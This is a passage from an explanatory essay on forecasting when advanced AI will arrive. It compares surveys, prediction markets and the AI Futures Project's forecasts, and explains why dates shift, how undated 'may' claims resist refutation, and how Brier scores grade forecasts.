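In every row, the predicted date moves later. For each year that passes without advanced AI, it moves by one year with a constant hazard and by two years with the falling hazard. The forecaster with the falling hazard is still certain that advanced AI will come eventually, because the sum 1/21 + 1/22 + 1/23 + ... is infinite. For the person who gave "never" 40%, the median starts in the 25th year and moves to the 30th after ten years without advanced AI. After that, there is no median, because arrival has become less likely than not.

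Davidson also assumes that the yearly chance of success falls as failures accumulate, but starts it much lower. If the chance was 1/300 in the first year of AI research, 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, reduce it only to 1/364. A long record of failure is weak evidence against success next year if there was little reason to expect quick success. Davidson left out all evidence about how close AI systems had come, so such a rule gives a starting point, not a forecast. Sevilla and Erdil's rule, applied to AI research since 1956, would put the median arrival date in 2096 regardless of what AI systems can do in 2026.

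So a receding date is a sign of error only if it moves further than the forecaster's own distribution allowed for. The forecaster with the even spread should see her date slip by half a year for each year that passes. If it slips by three years instead, she has also found new evidence or discovered a mistake. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project's median for the full automation of coding moved back by about 3–5 years, which is too much for eight months of non-arrival to explain. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, so the earlier date had rested partly on a poorer model.

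The reasons behind a forecast also affect how it should change over time. If a company says that advanced AI is twenty years away because five problems remain and each takes four years, then ten years later it should have solved two or three of them. If it still says twenty years, its researchers have either been slower than it expected or found problems it hadn't known about. Repeating the same forecast would make sense if advanced AI depended on a lucky breakthrough rather than steady progress.

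### The most likely year and the median

Under the constant hazard of 3.4%, the median is 20 years away, but the mode, the single most likely year, is always next year. Next year has a 3.4% chance, while the year after has only 3.3%, because advanced AI can arrive then only if it hasn't arrived already. A newspaper that compared this forecaster's mode from last year with her median from this year would report a delay of about two decades, even though her estimate of the hazard hadn't changed.

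Something like this happened to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in their November 2025 note that 2027 was their mode, not their median. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, said they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

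According to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI, as the AI Futures Project defines it, had a mode of 2028 and a median of 2030 in early 2026. The mode was one year later than in April 2025, and the median was about two and a half years later. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with the new median, which made the shift look like more than three years. It also accepted part of the blame for not reporting its old medians and new mode prominently.

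The mode, or most likely year, comes first because distributions like Kokotajlo's rise quickly to a peak and then have a long tail of later years. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of that year. A story can reasonably be set in the most likely year, but its readers should expect that year to pass without the event.

### Planning under a broad distribution

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree so much that anyone with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that the others see things more clearly. Many of the experts also have broad distributions. Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines, gave an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His forecast was for AI that could take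 over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

The disagreement among experts may be a weaker reason than it looks, because they often forecast different events, and some of the spread would vanish if they all forecast the same one. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, lists this mismatch among common mistakes. The breadth of the individual distributions is better evidence, since each is about a single event.

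A broad distribution rules out some common ways of planning. A minister who hears that the experts are unsure may pick the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear up doesn't work either, because it will probably last until the event is very close, when only crude responses are left. Planning only for the most likely period also fails. Kokotajlo's distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Someone who prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

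Ord recommends that governments and society as a whole do more to hedge against an early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. But people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. The world would also have changed by the time of a late arrival, perhaps with different leading companies and a different balance between the United States and China, so plans that depend on today's details are less useful.

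The clearest example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. Ord used to think that there wasn't enough time. But at a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. (Ord adds that work on AI risk may be worth more now than later because few people are doing it, which counts against slow projects.)

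A bare "may" can support part of this advice. If advanced AI may arrive within five years and may not arrive for fifty, a government shouldn't plan for only one date, and it should take any precaution that costs almost nothing. But this argument needs both of those dated claims, and "it may arrive some day" supplies neither.

To decide whether to write the book, the author needs a probability that advanced AI will arrive within five years. Suppose that a successful book would do 100 units of good if it came out in time and none otherwise, while a few quick articles would certainly do 50. The book is better only if the chance of arrival within five years is below 50%. At Ord's 20%, the book is expected to do 80 units of good, so the author should write it. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, which puts the chance above 50%, so for that milestone the author should write the articles.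 Ord and Kokotajlo would both agree that advanced AI may or may not arrive before the book has had its effect, so that claim alone cannot settle the choice.

Choosing the option with the best worst case requires no probabilities, but it ignores how unlikely the worst case may be. This rule favors the articles, since the book might come too late to have any effect, and it would still favor them if the chance of an early arrival were one in a million. So small a chance would be a poor reason to give up a book worth twice as much.

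However, the author can decide without a precise distribution. If she can say only that the chance of arrival within five years is between 5% and 40%, the book is worth between 60 and 95 units, and she should start writing.

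## How forecasters have dated advanced AI and how the dates moved

To choose between the book and the articles, the author needs a probability that advanced AI will arrive within five years. She would probably start with published forecasts, whose medians in 2026 run from 2027 to 2050. The medians differ partly because forecasters are dating different events and partly because they disagree about how soon the same events will happen. Most of the dates have moved earlier since 2021, some by more than a decade, so a forecast from two or three years ago may no longer match the forecaster's view.

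### Ninety-five early predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected them from books, papers and articles.

Armstrong converted each prediction into a single date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to guess whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

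The rules for converting predictions into dates affect the results. In an example from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, Armstrong's rules can date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions, and recorded the earliest year by which each person had implied that AI was more likely than not to have arrived. The median was 2037, while Armstrong's rules gave a median of 2030 both before and after the cleaning.

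About a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation, that someone who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important without risking being proved wrong during their current career. The cluster is only weak evidence for this, since a forecaster who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, can coherently say "twenty years" every year. The data are stronger evidence against another cynical theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

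A misread spreadsheet led Armstrong and Sotala (2012) to report that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were apparently those labelled "expert authority", which described how someone had arrived at a date, not whether they were an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the comparison by profession. The share of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for people working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

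AGI researchers have predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers, although the samples are small. In AI Impacts' data on predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic. People who already think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so the gap doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. People who volunteer predictions in public also give dates about a decade earlier than similar people in surveys, perhaps because those with surprising views are more eager to publicize them.

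Sotala (2016) argued that correcting the error did not make the experts' forecasts trustworthy. The experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists would not expect anyone to become skilled at this task. The last reason is the best, because people develop good judgment when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback about the arrival of advanced AI.

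By 2012, 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed. All 15 predictions were necessarily wrong, because human-level AI had not arrived, and the other 80 could not be checked yet. The failures therefore show that some forecasters were too optimistic, but nobody could be shown to be too pessimistic while human-level AI had still not arrived.

### Sixteen years earlier in two years

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, collectively predicted in 2021 that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. In 2022 they predicted 2037, and in 2023 they predicted 2033. Over those two years, the expected wait fell from 28 years to 10.

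The passage of time can't explain why the dates moved earlier, since a consistent forecaster's date moves later with each year that advanced AI doesn't arrive. The forecasters must have changed their minds, or different people must have joined them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in 2021, AI as good as ChatGPT had looked decades away, but ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

If forecasters in 2022 had expected to shorten their estimate again the next year, they should have shortened it right away. A long run of moves in the same direction would suggest that they were reacting too slowly to the evidence, but two such moves don't prove that they could have foreseen the second.

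### One survey, four dates

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science. High-level machine intelligence is harder to reach than advanced AI because it includes physical tasks.

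Each of the 1,714 people who answered this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved only one year earlier between those surveys and 13 years earlier in the year after.

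The 2047 date is therefore the year an averaged curve reaches 50%, not the median researcher's answer. Every gamma distribution also approaches 100% over time, so the method assigns no probability to "never", whatever the respondent believes. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting the curves and combining them involve judgment calls.

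The wording of the question had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues randomly divided the respondents into two groups:

- One group received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take to reach each.
- The other received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability of arrival within each.

A consistent person would describe the same distribution whichever version of the question she got. If she gives a 50% chance of arrival within 17 years, she must give at least 50% within 20. But the curve reached 50% after 17 years (about 2040) in the first group and after 34 years (about 2057) in the second. Since the versions were assigned at random, the difference almost certainly comes from the wording. One possible reason is that asking when the probability will reach 90% presupposes that it will, whereas someone asked about the next 50 years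 can answer 20%.

The headline figures combine both versions of the question in every wave of the survey, so the wording does not explain the change from 2060 to 2047. In 2023, even the version that yields later dates gave a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

A different group of 774 respondents dated "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later.

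Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the first question told people to assume that nothing disrupted science. Before answering the question about full automation, people also had to say when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. Another result in the survey fits the earlier date better. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human level during their careers, and at the same pace the median area would get there in 19 years.

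A journalist could cite the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people in 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

### What forecasters said in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor, and beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

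The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that advanced AI exists. If that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

These dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, so quoting 2050 alone makes the experts sound more confident than they are. Someone who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%). Her overall estimate would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

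The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier and concern narrower milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, dated an "automated coder" in August. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

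| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model and discuss the same evidence, but their 90% dates are up to forty years apart.

Kokotajlo's own median has also changed a lot. The group's medians for automated coding moved to later dates during 2025, but Kokotajlo's then went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027.

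The change in November was larger. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. He had also thought there was an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now the whole group thought one was likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially.

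To check this, they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. A simple extrapolation of recent progress gave July or September, and other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods start from the same few measurements of recent progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A forecast should change a lot after such a surprise, but this one could change as much again if METR revised its estimate.

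Other people changed their forecasts at the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The same post has a section on the many skeptics.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Condition | Median |
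|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | science not seriously disrupted | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | machines can do every job better and more cheaply | none stated | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
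| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | same | same | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of these forecasts are compatible. If building and improving robots took twenty years, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and machines that do every physical task better than people could arrive in 2047.

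*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Some forecast when AI will be able to do the work, others when businesses will use it, and others when it will transform society. They also disagree about whether today's methods can produce AGI, how quickly people would adopt it, and how fast capabilities would grow. Even people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

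However, the review is wrong to say that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would help explain the date of 2116, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions.

Real disagreement is easier to see between forecasts of nearly the same event. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would probably meet LEAP's standard for ability. Yet the median LEAP answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039. The panel also requires a reasonable price, and its members might take a while to agree. The LEAP answers also came six months before METR's report, and some respondents will since have moved their dates earlier. But these differences would have to account for more than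 a decade to explain the whole gap, so most of the disagreement is probably real.

The LEAP figures put the chance of advanced AI within five years below 20%, while on the AI Futures Project's figures it is probably above 50%. The writer choosing between the book and the articles should therefore write the book if she relies on LEAP and the articles if she relies on the AI Futures Project.

Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved toward earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues see as a stronger signal. They treat these methods as independent, but the people behind them have all watched the same few AI systems improve. If those systems give a misleading impression of how close advanced AI is, all the methods will err together.

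### Who was right about the last 18 months

The author could choose between the forecasters by looking at their records. Nobody has a record on the arrival of advanced AI, but many people have made shorter forecasts that have now come due. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with 18 months of progress. (Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is not the philosopher who thinks all future contingents are false.)

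Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but AI still improved faster than several of his forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July of that year.

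AI researchers made the largest error. In December 2024 over 1,000 of them answered a newer wave of the survey by Grace and colleagues. Their median date for AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Armstrong and Sotala had warned about such forecasts in 2012. They thought people could often predict how long steady work would take, but not when somebody would have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem.

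The AI Futures Project did comparatively well, although it erred in the other direction by expecting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

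These results are a good reason to expect faster progress on tests than most forecasters did in 2025, but a weaker reason to trust anyone's date for advanced AI. All the forecasts cover the same 18 months, and many may have gone wrong for the same reason. Todd, for instance, was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. If other forecasters missed the same acceleration, their errors should not be counted as independent evidence.

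Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to date the same 18 milestones in 2016 and 2023. The 2023 dates were later for 15 of them, which suggests that researchers had come to think the earlier dates too optimistic. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

How much to correct forecasts of advanced AI depends on which past forecasts they resemble. On FrontierMath, AI took about a year to make the progress that Todd had expected to take more than four. If LEAP's experts were wrong by the same factor, the 24 years between their survey and their median of 2050 would shrink to about six, and AGI would arrive around 2032. If they were as accurate as the forecasts about GDP and employment, the median would stay at 2050. The panel's definition of AGI falls between these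 cases, because AGI has to do nearly everything that professionals do at a desk, much of which is harder to test than mathematics, but it doesn't have to change the economy first. The author has good reason to raise her estimate of an early arrival above what most forecasters thought in 2025, but she can't determine from Todd's results how far to raise it.

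## What could show an undated claim wrong

Benjamin Todd could tell that most forecasters had underestimated AI because the dates in their forecasts had passed. "Advanced AI will arrive some day" has no such date. If advanced AI hasn't arrived after a thousand years, it could still arrive the year after. Even a missed deadline wouldn't refute "Advanced AI may arrive by 2040", because the speaker claimed only that arrival was possible. To refute a "may" claim, someone has to show that when the speaker made it, arrival was already impossible or people already knew it wouldn't happen.

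### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have an exact way to separate claims that waiting can refute from claims that it can't. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. They define safety and liveness roughly as follows:

> P is a safety property if and only if every run that violates P has a finite initial part after which every continuation violates P.

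> P is a liveness property if and only if every finite initial part of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

"Two computers never use the printer at once" is a safety property. A single collision in the log refutes it, and nothing that happens later can undo the collision. "Every document eventually gets printed" is a liveness property. Even a year's wait doesn't refute it, because the printer could still get to the document later. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero's "While there's life there's hope" in a footnote.

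"Advanced AI will arrive some day" is a liveness property of a history, which means that no finite record can refute it. "Advanced AI will never arrive" and "advanced AI will arrive by 2040" are safety properties, which a finite record can refute if they are false. An arrival would refute the first, and a record that reaches the end of 2040 without an arrival would refute the second. Adding a deadline to the undated claim therefore makes it stronger and also changes it from a liveness property to a safety property.

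Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. Take the prediction "advanced AI will arrive some day, but not before 2030". An arrival in 2029 would refute the safety part, "it won't arrive before 2030", but no amount of waiting can refute the liveness part, "it will arrive some day". Someone who wants to test a complicated prediction can look for its safety part.

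The definition of liveness allows a finite record to continue with any sequence of states, including ones that no real program could produce. In the real world, some continuations are impossible. If an asteroid killed everyone in 2031, "people will build advanced AI some day" would be false, although one can still write down a sequence of events in which people come back and build it. So a finite record can refute even an undated claim when combined with knowledge of how the world works, but waiting alone can't refute one.

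The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point about science in 1934. One white raven is enough to verify "there is a white raven", but no search can falsify it, because the raven might be somewhere nobody has looked. Conversely, one white raven falsifies "there are no white ravens", but no search can verify it. If the claim covers only a limited area, a search can settle it. People can search a whole room for a white raven, just as they can check every year up to 2040 for advanced AI.

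### What a record can settle

The table shows what two records would establish about five claims made in 2026. The "will" claims are judged by what happened afterwards, as in forecast scoring.

| Said in 2026: advanced AI ... | Advanced AI arrives in 2035 | No arrival by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| will arrive some day | verified | still undecided |
| will never arrive | refuted | still undecided |
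| will arrive by 2040 | verified | refuted |
| may arrive some day | verified | not refuted |
| may arrive by 2040 | verified | not refuted |

The two "may" claims concern which histories are possible rather than what happens in a single history, so they are neither safety nor liveness properties. A tester who runs a program once and sees it crash knows that it can crash, but a run without a crash doesn't show that it can't. She can run the program again, but we can't rerun history.

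If advanced AI arrives in 2035, that will show that both "may" claims were true in 2026 on the historical reading, because that future was still possible then. It will also show that they were true on the strict epistemic reading, because nobody in 2026 can have known that AI wouldn't arrive. It won't show this on the looser reading, which counts whatever people accept as knowledge, because everyone in 2026 might have accepted a mistaken proof that AI wouldn't arrive.

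If advanced AI doesn't arrive, that won't show that the claim was wrong, just as rolling a three doesn't show that a die couldn't have landed on six. Finding no six on the die would show that. Similarly, physicists might discover in 2045 that a limit on computation had made advanced AI impossible all along, which would refute the historical claim. The epistemic claim could fail because of what the speaker already knew. Suppose an executive said in 2026 that her company might build advanced AI by 2030, and a leaked memo shows that her engineers had already convinced her, correctly and with good evidence, that it couldn't. She misled her investors, and her claim was false because what she knew ruled it out.

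### Is a claim unjustified if waiting can't refute it?

On one view, a belief should make a difference to what someone expects to observe. A comment on jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of AI predictions on LessWrong, calls it a foundational tenet of the site that beliefs should "pay rent in anticipated experiences". Someone who believes only that advanced AI will arrive some day has no reason to be surprised by anything that happens in 2027 or 2047.

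The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey that grades its own predictions, sets an equally strict standard: "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. Without the deadline, the prediction would now look like a success, and nobody would learn that it had placed events too early.

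The other answer is no, because waiting is only one way to get evidence. To show that a program will eventually finish, engineers use what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument instead of running the program and waiting. This usually means finding a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. For example, a program that starts with a pile of documents and removes one at each step must finish, however big the pile is. Someone who doesn't know the size of the pile can therefore justify "it will finish" without being able to give a deadline.

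A comparable argument about advanced AI would need a list of obstacles that gets shorter and never gains new entries. Researchers keep finding new obstacles, so nobody has such a list, and this kind of proof isn't available for "will arrive some day". The claim that advanced AI "may arrive some day" needs much less evidence, and the existence of brains and the progress of existing machines already support it.

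Karl Popper's falsifiability criterion doesn't imply that an undated claim is unjustified. He used it to separate science from other subjects, not to decide which beliefs are reasonable. He also allowed that an existence claim could become testable as part of a larger theory. His example was element 72, now called hafnium. "There is an element with atomic number 72" can't be falsified on its own, but Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of the element's properties, which helped chemists find it.

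The second answer seems right. Years without an arrival can also weaken an undated claim without refuting it, as when 15 such years lowered one forecaster's confidence from 60% to 43%. But the first answer is right that a person who makes only undated claims may never build a track record, even if her claims are well justified, so other people have to judge her reasons for themselves.

### Making a "may" gradable

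Anyone who wants to grade "advanced AI may arrive some day" has to replace it with other claims. These first need a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the event has happened. According to the State of AI Report, each of its predictions has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". In 2025, for example, it predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents while spending on advertising by AI agents reached $5 billion. AI agents did start shopping, and one startup's founder reported about $1 billion a year in transactions, but the prediction was a miss because nobody could show that either number had been reached.

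Another of its 2025 predictions was that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" without human help at any stage. Three groups reported discoveries, but people disagreed about how significant they were, and the report's authors gave themselves a "partial". They could have avoided this dispute by saying in advance who would decide what was meaningful. The LEAP survey does this for AGI by using a majority vote of its panel to decide whether AGI exists. A vote is easy to count, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

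The next step is to give probabilities for several deadlines. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects these from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. On 26 June 2026 it showed a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035. It also showed 80% before 2039 and 78% before 2040, which can't both be right, because if AGI arrives before 2039 it also arrives before 2040. Suppose tickets that pay $1 were sold at these prices, all with the same criterion for AGI. Someone could buy "before 2040" for 78 cents and "not before 2039" for 20 cents. At least one ticket would pay out, so she would gain at least 2 cents. A forecaster who says only that AGI "may" arrive gives no probabilities that could be checked for this kind of inconsistency.

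Earlier events help because nobody wants to wait until 2040 for the first grade. They need deadlines too. "First AI will automate coding, then advanced AI will arrive" is wrong only if advanced AI arrives first, so a world in which neither ever happens doesn't refute it by any date. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks that AI has a 90% chance of automating coding by 2031 if advanced AI is going to arrive by 2035, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If 2031 ends and AI hasn't automated coding, her probability should fall to

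> (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

If AI has automated coding by then, it should rise to 75%. Either way, she learns a lot four years before her main deadline.

### Scoring three forecasters

The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared error:

> Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who gives 100% to an event that doesn't happen scores 1.

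Suppose that in 2026 Ana, Ben and Carla agree on a criterion for advanced AI. Ana gives a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 70% by the end of 2035 and 80% by the end of 2040. Ben gives 10%, 20% and 40% for the same dates. Carla says that it may arrive by each of those dates.

If advanced AI arrives in 2035, the first answer is no and the other two are yes. Ana's scores are 0.4² = 0.16, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2² = 0.04, which average about 0.10. Ben's are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.36, which average about 0.34.

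| Average Brier score | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | No arrival by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Carla | none | none | none |

Carla can say she was right in every column, but so can Ana and Ben, who also thought advanced AI might or might not arrive by each date. Carla has no score because "may" doesn't correspond to a number. If advanced AI arrives in 2035, probabilities that fit her claim could score anything from almost 0 to almost 0.67.

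Treating "may" as 50% would reward Carla for not committing herself. She would score 0.25 in every column, better than Ben in the first two and better than Ana in the last. It would also attribute to her the strange view that advanced AI has an even chance of arriving by 2030 and no chance of arriving in the ten years after that.

Brier scores also encourage honesty. If someone's real probability is p and she reports q, the score she should expect is

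> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. If Ana really thinks the chance is 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 from saying so, 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

One arrival date is too little evidence to show whether Ana or Ben is the better forecaster, even with three deadlines. If advanced AI arrived in 2035, Ben would be ahead at the end of 2030, with a score of 0.01 to Ana's 0.16, but the arrival would then put Ana ahead. Since the same event settles all three questions, it would be better to score Ana and Ben on dozens of earlier events as well.

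### A date without a definition

The last of nine entries in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The list doesn't define AGI, and neither does the introduction to *State of AI Report 2026* by Nathan Benaich (2026), the investor who writes the report. The prediction has a date but no threshold, so it doesn't meet the report's own standard.

Even the deadline for "AGI 2027" is unclear. Each report's predictions cover the next 12 months, and the following year's report grades them. The 2026 report came out on 8 October. If the next one appears at the same time of year, it will have to grade "AGI 2027" with nearly three months of 2027 left. The report hasn't always been strict about deadlines. It once graded its prediction about the 2024 US election as a partial, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time."

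Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), concludes that nobody can grade the prediction, because a year from now one person will say that AGI is here, another will say that it is far off, and neither will be able to prove the other wrong. Lee also suggests that leaving AGI undefined may be more honest, since people don't agree on what it is and choosing a definition more or less chooses the date. But a forecaster who is unsure which definition matters can give a probability for each of several, which would be both honest and gradable.

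The other predictions on the list provide some information. One is that an autonomous AI team will beat a human-led team at research on AI models when both have equal time and computing power. This prediction isn't perfectly precise, but it will probably come true if advanced AI arrives in 2027. If it clearly fails, that would be evidence against "AGI 2027" on most definitions.

In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the opposite prediction, that there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have at least proposed a test. They listed ten difficult tasks and said that an AI that could do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Benaich could adopt that test, or any other, before 2027 begins.

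### If the event may already have happened

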